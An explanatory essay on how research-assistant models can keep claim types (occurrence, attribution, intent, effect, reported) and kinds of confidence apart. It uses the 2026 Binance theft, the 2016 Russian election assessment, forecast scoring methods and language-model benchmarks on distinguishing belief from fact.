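# Training research-assistant models to keep claim types and confidence levels separate

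## What kinds of claim does a research report make, and what does a confidence level measure?

A research-assistant model is a language model that searches for sources, reads them and writes a cited answer or report. OpenAI, Google and other companies sell such systems, often under the name "deep research". When the user enters a question, the model drafts a plan, usually a list of smaller questions, and sends queries to a search engine. It reads some of the results and may search again when a page raises a new point. Then it writes the report, with links to the pages it cites. A run takes minutes and can cover dozens of sources.

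A finished report usually mixes several kinds of claim. It may state that something happened, who did it, why they did it and what it caused, sometimes in a single paragraph and in the same tone. These claims need different evidence, and one can be well supported while the next is close to a guess. News coverage of the October 2026 theft from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, is a useful example because it contains all four kinds.

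### Four claim types and the reported claim

An *occurrence claim* is a claim that something happened or was the case. Here the claim is that on 29 October somebody stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The evidence is very good. Blockchains are public ledgers of cryptocurrency transactions, so outsiders could count the money that left. AsiaOne's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $8b hack on Binance* (2026) reports that TRM, a firm that traces stolen cryptocurrency, counted about $6.36 billion leaving on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance gave a similar figure. The ledgers don't show whether the owner agreed to the transfers, so to call them theft we rely on Binance, which has little reason to invent a loss of that size.

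Smaller occurrence claims in the same story are less settled. Estimates of how much of the money companies froze range from about $2.7 billion to about $3 billion, depending on who counted and when. A summary that replaces "frozen" with "recovered" also changes the claim, because frozen money may never be returned. White (2026) explains in *It's always North Korea* that about $2.4 billion of the frozen money was in stablecoins, tokens that their issuers can destroy and reissue to Binance. Some of the rest may stay locked where neither the thief nor Binance can reach it.

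An *attribution claim* is a claim about who or what carried out an act. Crediting a source is called citation. On 31 October the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, as the tracing firms TRM, Elliptic and Chainalysis had already done. White describes the kind of evidence these firms use: North Korean hackers have habitual ways of funding wallets, making test transactions and laundering what they take, and they sometimes reuse wallets. Elliptic linked one destination wallet to an earlier theft from another exchange, Bitget.

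This is decent evidence, but all of it is circumstantial. The three firms also read the same public ledgers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft, urges crypto industry*, that TraderTraitor hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers almost at once, so people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are watching the launderers. If he is right, the laundering pattern identifies the launderers directly and the thieves only by association, since another gang with the same launderers might leave a similar trail. The wallets and test transactions from before the theft do not have this weakness.

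Evidence that ties particular people to the act would settle the attribution. This could be proof that they controlled the machines that sent the commands, an intercepted order, or testimony from someone who took part. Investigators may have some of this evidence, but they will not find all of it at Binance, whose chief executive said the attacker had destroyed tools and traces.

Most readers know of the attribution of the theft to North Korea only as a *reported claim*, a claim that someone said something. A reported claim can be true even when what the person said is false. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) quotes the FBI's statement that North Korea "was responsible". *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "a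 trite provocation". Both reported claims are true, and a copy of each statement is enough to confirm what each party said, but not to establish who took the money.

The statements still have value as evidence, because the FBI has investigators on the case and access to material that outsiders lack. North Korea's denial changes the odds very little, because the country has denied most such accusations and would presumably have denied this one whether or not it was guilty. But accepting the accusation as true because the FBI made it requires a judgment about the FBI, and writers often make that judgment without saying so. Greig wrote that the agencies "alleged" North Korean responsibility. Two weeks after the theft, The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* referred simply to the North Korean hackers who stole the money.

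A reported claim can also pass through several sources. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, puts the frozen or intercepted money at around $2.85 billion by 3 November, "according to the report, as cited by BleepingComputer". This is a journalist's account of a news site's account of the victim's account, and a model that cites Constantin for the figure adds a fourth layer.

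An *intent claim* is a claim about what an actor was trying to achieve, in this case that North Korea took the money to pay for weapons. Greig quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI deputy director, who stated as a general fact that North Korea "uses stolen money to fund its weapons of mass destruction program". The general pattern has support. White cites a 2023 claim by US officials that cybercrime paid for around half of the country's ballistic missile programme, and a 2025 report by an international sanctions-monitoring team which found that North Korea had used stablecoins in sales of military equipment and of copper, a raw material for munitions.

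None of this evidence is about the Binance money, most of which was still moving between wallets or frozen when Kaiser wrote. It is also evidence of how money was spent, which is an imperfect guide to why it was stolen. Other experts describe the aim more loosely, as raising foreign currency for a struggling economy under sanctions, and say the nuclear programme is one of the things that currency pays for. Orders, internal documents or testimony from someone who planned the theft could settle whether the aim was weapons or revenue. The claim that North Korea stole the money for weapons also can't be more probable than the claim that North Korea stole it, so any doubt about the attribution applies to both.

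An *effect claim* is a claim that one thing caused a change in another, compared with what would have happened without it. The comparison is the difficult part, since nobody gets to observe the other course of events. For Binance the interesting effect claim concerns an AI tool, and it needs some of the timeline that Constantin takes from the company's incident report:

- In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
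- In September a fake company put another engineer through several interviews and gave him a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October the attackers used his computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

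Constantin comes close to claiming that the AI tool made the theft possible by writing in the opening sentence that the hackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets". The timeline later in the same article supports a narrower claim, that the tool helped the hackers reach two developers' systems. They took control of the wallets nine days later using stolen credentials.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, gave The Jerusalem Post a similar reading. He said that the attackers had used the tool "as part of reaching two more engineers' computers", and he said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." He thought the tool's use was the one new thing about the attack, and he did not say that the theft would have succeeded without the tool, so it would be careless to summarize him as denying that AI mattered.

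The claim that the tool played a part in the theft is well supported, but whether the theft depended on the tool is still open. That depends on whether the attackers had another way to get from the computer they compromised in September to those of the two wallet developers. Binance's logs might show which permissions the tool had that the engineer's own account lacked. Testers could also rebuild the network, switch the tool off and try the same attack.

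Effect claims can also mislead by naming only one of an event's necessary causes. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding (Landymore, 2026) drew on the same incident report as Constantin. (Vibe coding means writing software by telling an AI model what to build.) Landymore's headline picks out the download in June, and Constantin's picks out the fake interview in September. Both can be right if the theft needed both. But giving a single cause after "because" leads readers to think the others hardly mattered, and vibe coding is a weak cause here. The engineer wanted an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. An advertisement for some other popular program might have fooled him just as well.

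### Three things that go by the name of confidence

A research-assistant model has three ways to tell its reader how far to trust each of these claims, and ordinary English uses "confidence" for all three.

A *stated probability* is a number, such as 0.8, for the chance that a claim is true. A *confidence level* rates how good the evidence behind a judgment is, normally as low, moderate or high. *Expressed certainty* is how sure the text sounds, which depends on whether it uses words such as "may", "suggests" or "proves".

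TRM's attribution shows how easily probability, confidence level and expressed certainty can be confused. AsiaOne reported that the firm thought a North Korean unit was "likely" behind the theft, then quoted the firm: "We make this judgment with high confidence." "Likely" expresses a probability, and official rules for intelligence analysts tie such words to ranges of numbers. "High confidence" rates the evidence, so a reader who takes it to mean "almost certain" has mistaken that rating for a probability. The headline of TRM Labs' own article, *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*, has no qualifier. Like the FBI's sentence, it sounds completely sure but gives neither a probability nor a confidence level.

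A claim can be likely with low confidence, because probability and evidence are different things. Within hours of the theft, before the tracing firms had begun to comment, someone suggested that the thief might be North Korea, and White answered, "Very likely." White's reason was that North Korea is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size. That track record justifies a high probability, but it is thin evidence because it contains nothing about this particular theft and itself consists of earlier attributions. An honest label at that point would have been "very likely, low confidence". By the time the firms had matched wallets and the FBI had made its statement, the probability might have risen only a little, but there was much more evidence for it.

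A confidence level indicates how much a stated probability could change with new evidence. Suppose two analysts each put the chance that a certain group carried out an attack at 0.8. One has seen five similar attacks, of which the group did four. The other has seen 500, of which it did 400. If they then learn that someone else carried out one more similar attack, the first analyst's figure drops to 4/6, or 0.67, while the second's becomes 400/501, which is still about 0.80. A reader who had to act on the original figures would have wanted to know which one could change so much after a single new case. High confidence can also go with a middling probability, as when someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times puts the chance of heads at 0.5.

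### Scoring stated probabilities

Stated probabilities have a big advantage over the other two, which is that anyone can score them once we know whether the claims are true. The table shows ten claims from an invented report. The last column gives the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

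| Claim | Claim type | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | occurrence | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| 2 | occurrence | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| 3 | attribution | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| 4 | effect | 0.9 | false | 0.81 |
| 5 | occurrence | 0.6 | true | 0.16 |
| 6 | attribution | 0.6 | true | 0.16 |
| 7 | intent | 0.6 | false | 0.36 |
| 8 | effect | 0.6 | false | 0.36 |
| 9 | attribution | 0.2 | false | 0.04 |
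| 10 | intent | 0.2 | false | 0.04 |

The *Brier score* is the average of the last column, which is 1.96 / 10 = 0.196. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better than that. Claim 4 alone accounts for two fifths of the total, because squaring the errors gives confident mistakes more weight. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold.

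*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Of the four claims at 0.9, three were true, which is 0.75. Of the four at 0.6, half were true, and of the two at 0.2, none. The forecaster was too high in every group. *Expected calibration error* condenses this into one number. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the share of true claims in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's portion of all the claims:

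0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14

*Discrimination* is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. A common measure, the area under the ROC curve, compares every true claim with every false one. It is the fraction of these pairs in which the true claim has the higher probability, with a tie counting as half. The table has five true and five false claims, so there are 25 pairs. The total is 19.5, including half-points for ties, and 19.5 / 25 = 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5.

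A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Since half of the ten claims are true, someone who says 0.5 every time has a calibration error of zero, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which claims are true. Another forecaster might give 0.51 to every true claim and 0.49 to every false one. This forecaster discriminates perfectly but has a calibration error of 0.49 and a Brier score of 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5.

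The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. For the table, it splits exactly into three parts: 0.25 for the difficulty of the set, minus 0.075 for how far the three groups differ in their share of true claims, plus 0.021 for miscalibration, which again gives 0.196. A better Brier score may therefore mean better calibration, better discrimination or an easier set of claims, and readers have to look at the parts to know which.

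Ten claims can illustrate calibration but are far too few to measure it. In a group of four claims, the share that are true can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so even an ideal forecaster who gives each claim a probability of 0.9 will show a gap of at least 0.1. Real evaluations use hundreds or thousands of claims and group them into ranges of probability, so the calibration error depends partly on where the evaluator sets the boundaries between ranges.

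Pooling is the more serious problem for research reports. In the table, the three occurrence claims had an average stated probability of 0.8, and all were true. The two effect claims averaged 0.75, and both were false. So the forecaster was too cautious about what happened and badly overconfident about what caused what. The single figure of 0.14 doesn't show either error.

An evaluator also has to record whether each claim turned out to be true. The Binance transfers could be checked on public ledgers within minutes, but what the thieves wanted the money for, and whether they could have managed without the AI tool, may remain unknown for years. If the evaluator drops the unresolved claims, most of those left to score are occurrence claims. A model could look well calibrated on these even though nobody had checked its judgments about motives and causes.

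## What is lost when several claims get one verdict?

A merged verdict is one conclusion, with one level of certainty, covering claims of different types. Suppose a research-assistant model investigates delays at a port and reports that a rival port very likely broke into the operator's computers to steal its customer list, causing the delays. That sentence makes claims about occurrence, attribution, intent and effect. "Very likely" can be right for all four only if the evidence for each is about equally good.

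### Four probabilities and their product

Say the evidence supports these probabilities:

| Claim | Claim type | Probability, given the claims it depends on | Probability on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody broke into the port's computers | occurrence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The rival port did it | attribution | 0.90 if there was a break-in | 0.88 |
| The rival wanted the customer list | intent | 0.60 if the rival did it | 0.53 |
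| The break-in caused the delays | effect | 0.20 if there was a break-in | 0.20 |

The rival can be responsible only if the break-in happened, so the attribution claim has a probability of 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88. The intent claim also depends on the rival having carried out the break-in, so its probability is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.53. The effect claim, that malware slowed the cranes, depends on the break-in but not on who installed the malware or why, so its probability is 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.20.

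The chance that the whole sentence is true is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.20 ≈ 0.11. This assumes the effect is independent of who acted and why, which may be wrong. An intruder who wanted to disrupt the port would be more likely to cause delays than one who only wanted to copy a file. Without the assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20, because a combined claim is never more probable than its least probable part.

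The story as a whole is probably false, although the break-in almost certainly happened. A model that gave every claim a probability of 0.11 might lead the port to ignore a real intrusion. If it instead extended its high confidence in the break-in to every other claim, the port might blame hackers for delays that probably had another cause.

The Brier score, the average squared error, measures the loss. If the probabilities in the table are right, a forecaster who states them separately can expect a score of 0.13. A forecaster who has to give all four claims the same probability does best with the average of the four, 0.65, and can expect 0.23. Giving them all 0.98 has an expected score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

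A merged verdict is also hard to revise. Suppose the port learns that several gangs use the same malware, and the attribution drops from 0.90 to 0.50. The intent claim then falls from 0.53 to 0.29. The effect claim, "the break-in caused the delays," stays at 0.20 because it doesn't depend on who broke in, though if it were worded as "the rival caused the delays," it would fall from 0.18 to 0.10. A reader who has only one number for the whole story can't work out these changes.

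### The 2016 election assessment

In December 2016 President Obama asked the US intelligence agencies for everything they knew about Russian interference in that year's presidential election. The CIA, the FBI and the NSA, which intercepts communications, wrote the assessment. They released a declassified version on 6 January 2017, together with a note on their methods, as the Intelligence Community's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017). Its main judgments cover several claim types:

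| Judgment | Claim type | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Russian military intelligence used WikiLeaks and other outlets to release stolen data | attribution | high |
| Putin ordered an influence campaign aimed at the election | attribution | high |
| The campaign's goals were to undermine faith in US democracy and to harm Hillary Clinton | intent | high |
| Putin and his government developed a clear preference for Donald Trump | intent (a preference, which need not lead to action) | high |
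| They "aspired" to help Trump's chances by discrediting Clinton | intent | high (CIA, FBI), moderate (NSA) |
| Russian activity affected the outcome | effect | none, because the agencies did not assess it |

The split rating for "aspired" came late. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes the meeting on 19 December 2016 at which analysts went through the first draft line by line. ("Tradecraft" here means the professional methods of analysis.) The draft had a single finding on three goals: undermining faith in US democracy, denigrating Clinton and helping Trump win. Several high-quality sources supported the first two goals, and everyone at the meeting was comfortable with high confidence in those.

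The NSA and a few others did not want to express high confidence in the goal of helping Trump. They pointed out that the sources were few and uncorroborated, and that a different reading was possible. The drafters agreed to judge that goal separately, and the NSA settled on moderate confidence. If the draft had gone out unchanged, readers would have seen high confidence in all three goals, though the best evidence concerned only two of them.

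The separate judgment relied heavily on one classified CIA report. CBS News' *Gabbard releases more Russia documents, prompting concerns over intelligence sources* quotes the disputed sentence, in which a human source described Putin's decision to leak Democratic Party emails. The source said that Putin thought Clinton had the better odds and referred to Trump as the candidate "whose victory Putin was counting on". A senior CIA officer said of the clause that "five people read it five ways". "Counting on" could mean that Putin wanted Trump to win, expected him to win, or had made plans that required it. The CIA's reviewers checked the raw intelligence and concluded that the original analysts had chosen the reading that best fitted it.

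Apart from that report, the analysts had the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and the inference that whatever hurts Clinton in a two-person race helps Trump. The reviewers called this reasoning sensible but noted that it was still an inference. They wrote that the judgment "struggled to stand" once it was on its own.

The inference is weaker than it looks because it treats a consequence as a motive. Attacks on Clinton would help Trump whether or not that was their purpose, and someone who expected her to win might attack her only to weaken her presidency. The Intelligence Community judged that the Russian campaign focused more on undermining her future presidency when she looked likely to win. The leaks therefore fit either aim, and distinguishing the two requires evidence about what Putin wanted.

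#### The reviews and who ordered them

The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had a Republican chairman, voted unanimously in January 2017 to open its inquiry. Its *Committee Findings on the 2017 Intelligence Community Assessment* (2018) called the assessment "a sound intelligence product" and described the disagreement between the agencies as reasonable and openly debated. Its fuller review, the fourth volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, found the differing confidence levels justified and reported no significant problems with the analysis. The committee did note that the agencies had not formally compared competing hypotheses, partly because of the short deadline.

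The Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee also investigated and was harsher. It concluded in 2018 that analysts had used proper tradecraft for most of the assessment's judgments but not for those on Putin's strategic intentions. The committee's chairman, Devin Nunes, had meanwhile ordered a longer study, the *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025). It stayed classified until July 2025, when Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard released it at Trump's direction.

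The report was partisan but detailed. The House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) says staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources and conducted 20 interviews. They saw the intelligence reports that the agencies had cited but couldn't search for others. According to CBS News, they argued that the analysts had ignored plausible alternative explanations and had not looked hard enough at the human source's motives and closeness to Putin. emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), a blog post hostile to the report, summarizes another finding, that 12 of the 15 sources behind the judgment were unremarkable but the judgment rested mainly on three flawed ones.

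Gabbard's office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), summarized the report in a press release, *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025). One of its arguments is that Putin held back the most damaging material on Clinton until after the election, which he would not have done if he had wanted Trump to win. This is a fair point against the claim that helping Trump was Putin's main aim. It is a weaker objection to the agencies' more modest claim that he aspired to help "when possible", because a leader who expected Clinton to win had a reason to save material for her presidency.

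John Ratcliffe, whom Trump had appointed CIA director, ordered the CIA's own review in May 2025, and the agency's analysts wrote it. They found that the "aspired" judgment deserved moderate confidence, as the NSA had thought, and that the drafters had left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. But they praised much of the other analysis, which cited 173 intelligence reports, and judged the assessment as a whole "defensible".

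The people who ordered these reviews had very different political interests, yet every review that found serious fault found it in the judgments about what Putin wanted. House Republicans had a strong political motive to discredit the whole document, so their acceptance of most of its judgments carries more weight than the same from Democrats would. The reviewers disagree about how serious the problem is. The Senate committee thought either confidence level was reasonable, the CIA's analysts thought "high" was one level too high, and the House staff thought the analysis had failed.

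Neither they nor the original agencies gave a probability that the judgment was true, so readers have only the ratings of the evidence.

#### How the claims merged again

People who argued about the assessment merged judgments that the agencies had kept separate. Gabbard wrote on X, as CBS News reports, that the assessment promoted the "LIE" that Putin and his government "helped President Trump win the 2016 election", which is a claim about effect. The agencies had written that Putin aspired to help, and that they had not assessed the impact on the outcome because US intelligence does not analyse American politics or public opinion.

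The ODNI press release makes the same mistake with a remark by James Clapper, who oversaw the assessment as Obama's director of national intelligence. It quotes him telling an interviewer that he thought the Russians had "actually influenced the outcome", and presents this as a sign that he believed the assessment's conclusions. But the assessment reached no conclusion about the outcome, so Clapper was giving his own view.

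Democrats also merged claims. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) argues that the Steele dossier, an unverified set of allegations about Trump and Russia, played no part in the assessment's conclusions. The latest support it quotes is the CIA reviewers' praise for the assessment's rigour, but that praise was for the document in general. The reviewers complained that the main text gave the dossier undeserved credibility by referring to it as a supporting point for the "aspired" judgment. The Democrats also cite the Senate Intelligence Committee, which is better support because the senators concluded that the agencies had not used the dossier for any judgment.

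A hurried reader could mistake two statements in the assessment for findings about the campaign's effect. The agencies thought that Russian intelligence would regard the campaign as at least a qualified success, which is a claim about what Russian officials believed. They also reported that the kinds of election systems Russian hackers had got into were not involved in counting votes. That makes it less plausible that hackers changed the result by altering the count, but it isn't evidence about whether leaks or propaganda changed anyone's vote.

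#### A later study of the effect

Answering that question takes a different kind of evidence. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) examined part of the question in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organization that ran social media accounts posing as Americans. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and a polling company recorded how they voted. The researchers then matched the answers to the posts in each person's feed and tested whether people exposed to more Russian posts moved towards Trump.

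They found no sign of it. Compared with a simulation in which nobody saw the Russian posts, actual exposure was associated with a 0.18-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading, saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed had about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media.

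Even the top of the interval, a rise of 0.78 points among users, would come to only roughly 0.16 points across the electorate, since about a fifth of American adults used Twitter at the time. This assumes that users voted at the same rate as everyone else. Trump won Michigan, his narrowest state win, by about 0.2 points.

The study is good evidence, though not proof, against a large effect from these posts. Eady and colleagues observed exposure rather than assigning it at random, and they warn that they can't confidently call the relationship causal. They also did not study Facebook or the hacked emails, and the emails were central to the intelligence assessment. A report that cited this study for "Russian interference had no effect on the election" would be treating one channel as the whole campaign. It would need to make a separate claim about the effect of the leaks and support it with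 other evidence.

### How three professions keep judgments apart

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, is a directive for US intelligence analysts. It sets the probability ranges for words such as "likely" and treats confidence separately. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They must also distinguish the information they collected from their own assumptions and judgments, and say what would follow if an important assumption turned out to be wrong.

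The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, also uses two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among its sources (low, medium or high), and to combine these into a confidence level from very low to very high. Authors can add a likelihood term where they can quantify the uncertainty. When a finding about an effect depends on a finding about its cause, the note suggests rating the certainty of each independently.

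The two organizations attach different numbers to the same words. Here are the port claims on both scales:

| Claim | Probability | US intelligence term | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in happened | 0.98 | almost certain (95–99%) | very likely (90–100%) |
| Rival did it | 0.88 | very likely (80–95%) | likely (66–100%) |
| Rival wanted the customer list | 0.53 | roughly even chance (45–55%) | about as likely as not (33–66%) |
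| Break-in caused the delays | 0.196 | very unlikely (5–20%) | unlikely (0–33%) |

A research-assistant model that copies "very likely" from both an intelligence report and a climate report has copied two different claims, because the reports use different probability scales. To keep the claims distinct, it would need to give the number each report means, or at least name the scale.

Many panels that write clinical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They list the outcomes that matter to patients, such as strokes, deaths and side effects, and then rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials normally starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Panels lower the rating for a risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates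 or signs that some studies went unpublished. They can raise it when, for example, an observed effect is very large.

A panel might therefore have high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure and low certainty that it prevents deaths. It rates the strength of its recommendation separately, because advice also depends on costs, harms and what patients want. Under the usual rules, Eady and colleagues' study would start at low certainty because it is observational, and it would count as indirect evidence about the Russian campaign as a whole.

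None of these systems sorts claims into occurrence, attribution, intent and effect. GRADE deals almost entirely with effects, so its rules help little with a question about motive. ICD 203 applies to any major judgment, but it leaves analysts to decide where one judgment ends and the next begins. In the methods note accompanying the 2017 assessment, the Intelligence Community described attribution itself as "a series of judgments" that can include the perpetrator's motives. ICD 203 was already in force when the drafters put three goals into one finding, and the goals were separated only because colleagues objected.

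People also have trouble using the scales. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence officers, reports that agencies disagreed about what should determine a confidence level and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate". Senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence. This led to the rule against combining them, but the confusion continued. In climate science, Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied their scales inconsistently, and Khanna and Mastrandrea write that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment instead of a process others could repeat.

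The university's paper calls it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then claim low confidence in that judgment. Invasions are so rare on any given day that only very good evidence could justify "almost certainly". A strong track record can justify a high probability on thin evidence, but without one, an analyst who pairs high probability with low confidence has probably got one of the two ratings wrong.

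### Do readers need one bottom line?

One objection to separate ratings is that people read reports to make decisions, and separate ratings leave them to do the combining themselves. The intelligence agencies accept part of this objection. ODNI's standard requires both the separate judgments and a clear main message at the start of every report. If a report contains several judgments, the main message must be "drawn collectively from those judgments".

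A short summary can keep the claims separate. For the port, it could read, "Somebody almost certainly broke into the port's computers, and a rival very likely did it. The odds that the rival wanted the customer list are close to even, and the break-in probably did not cause the delays." This takes a few seconds longer to read than the merged version and would lead to different decisions.

Another way to keep a message simple is to leave out the weak claims. In December 2016, two senior CIA leaders responsible for Russia urged the agency's director to drop the "aspired" judgment because it was weakly supported and the rest of the assessment did not need it. The CIA's reviewers acknowledged that sceptical readers may reject a whole analysis over one judgment that looks exaggerated. Later events suggest that the two leaders were right about the risk.

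But leaving a claim out also has drawbacks. Many readers wanted to know above all whether Putin had tried to help Trump, and if the agencies had said nothing, people with less evidence would have answered instead. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A research-assistant model often faces the same choice, because its user may have asked specifically about motive or cause. It should answer and rate that answer separately. Weak claims that nobody asked about and that no decision depends on are better left out.

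The objection is strongest for long reports. If a model attached a probability and a confidence level to each of 200 sentences, few people would read them, and the two scales would probably cause the same confusion they caused at the intelligence agencies. ODNI asks for explanations of uncertainty only for major judgments. A model could also limit its explanations to major judgments and keep the ratings for minor claims where a reader can look them up.

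When someone does need a single rating, it should depend on the decision they face. GRADE panels usually set their overall certainty at the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the recommendation, so good evidence about blood pressure can't hide poor evidence about deaths. The port's managers could also choose the figure that fits their decision. They should use the 0.98 to decide whether to replace their security software, the 0.88 to decide whether to accuse the rival in public, and the 0.20 to decide whether to ask their insurer to pay for the delays.

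## Can language models tell these kinds of claim apart?

A research-assistant model can rate claims separately only if it recognizes that they are separate claims. The clearest test results concern the distinction between a claim and a report that someone made it, and the distinction between causing something and merely occurring alongside it. Models usually do well when asked about these distinctions directly, but they often fail to apply them when the distinctions matter only as a step in another task, as they do when a model writes a report.

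### Reported claims and facts

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models separate what is true from what somebody believes. It puts true and false statements into 13 kinds of question. Some ask whether a statement is true. Others present a belief, as in "I believe that..." or "Mary believes that...", and ask whether the person holds it. The right answer to a belief question is the same whether or not the statement is true.

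A later version covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, because they corrected the user instead. When the false belief was Mary's rather than the user's, their accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for older models. The newer models' errors on users' beliefs therefore seem to come more from a habit of correcting people than from an inability to tell belief from fact. Mary's case is also more like a research report, which often describes what the FBI or a company believes.

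Ordinary text is harder because nobody marks out the claims or lists who made them. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) gave models sentences from FactBank, a collection in which annotators recorded who presents each event as real. One example is "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer vouches only for Trurit having said this, while Trurit vouches for the phasing-out. The best scores were 78.9 for writers' own commitments and 25.3 for those of people and companies mentioned in the text, where 100 would mean finding every commitment and adding no wrong ones.

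That second score overstates the confusion, because a model got credit only if it picked the same event word as the annotators, named the right source and chose the right label. Murzaku and Rambow sorted 326 errors made by the best model, and 150 were disagreements about which words counted as events. But 123 were mistakes about the source, and in many of these the model credited the writer with somebody else's claim. A research assistant that makes this mistake presents a reported claim as fact. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

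Quotation marks don't show which kind of claim a sentence makes either, because writers quote people for different reasons. *FactAppeal* (2025), a scheme for annotating news, separates sentences that cite a source as evidence for a fact from sentences that only report a remark. When an article quotes Elon Musk predicting that Starship will land on Mars, it reports his prediction without offering it as evidence that the landing will happen.

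#### How much a report should count

A model can label a report correctly and still treat it as fact when drawing a conclusion. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested this with short descriptions of everyday scenes. The model gave the probability of a statement about the scene, then gave it again in a separate conversation with one extra piece of evidence. The evidence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and the rest of the wording stayed the same.

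Jhang ran 15 setups, some with recent commercial models. When evidence was presented as something the model had "learned", the model's probability moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. Presenting the same evidence as hearsay reduced that movement by only 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 setups, and the other two showed no clear reduction. The table gives the average change in probability for four of the models.

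| Model | Opposing evidence, learned | Opposing evidence, "someone said" | Supporting evidence, learned | Supporting evidence, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |

Whether these discounts are too small depends on how reliable the speaker is. Suppose a fact would hold in 60 per cent of cases if a statement were true and in 20 per cent if it were false. Starting from even odds, someone who learns the fact should move to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, a rise of 25 points. Now suppose they only hear it from someone who would say it nine times in ten if it held and one time in ten if it didn't. That speaker would say it in 58 per cent of cases if the statement were true (0.60 × 0.9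 + 0.40 × 0.1) and in 26 per cent if it were false. The probability should then be 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.26) = 0.69, a rise of 19 points instead of 25.

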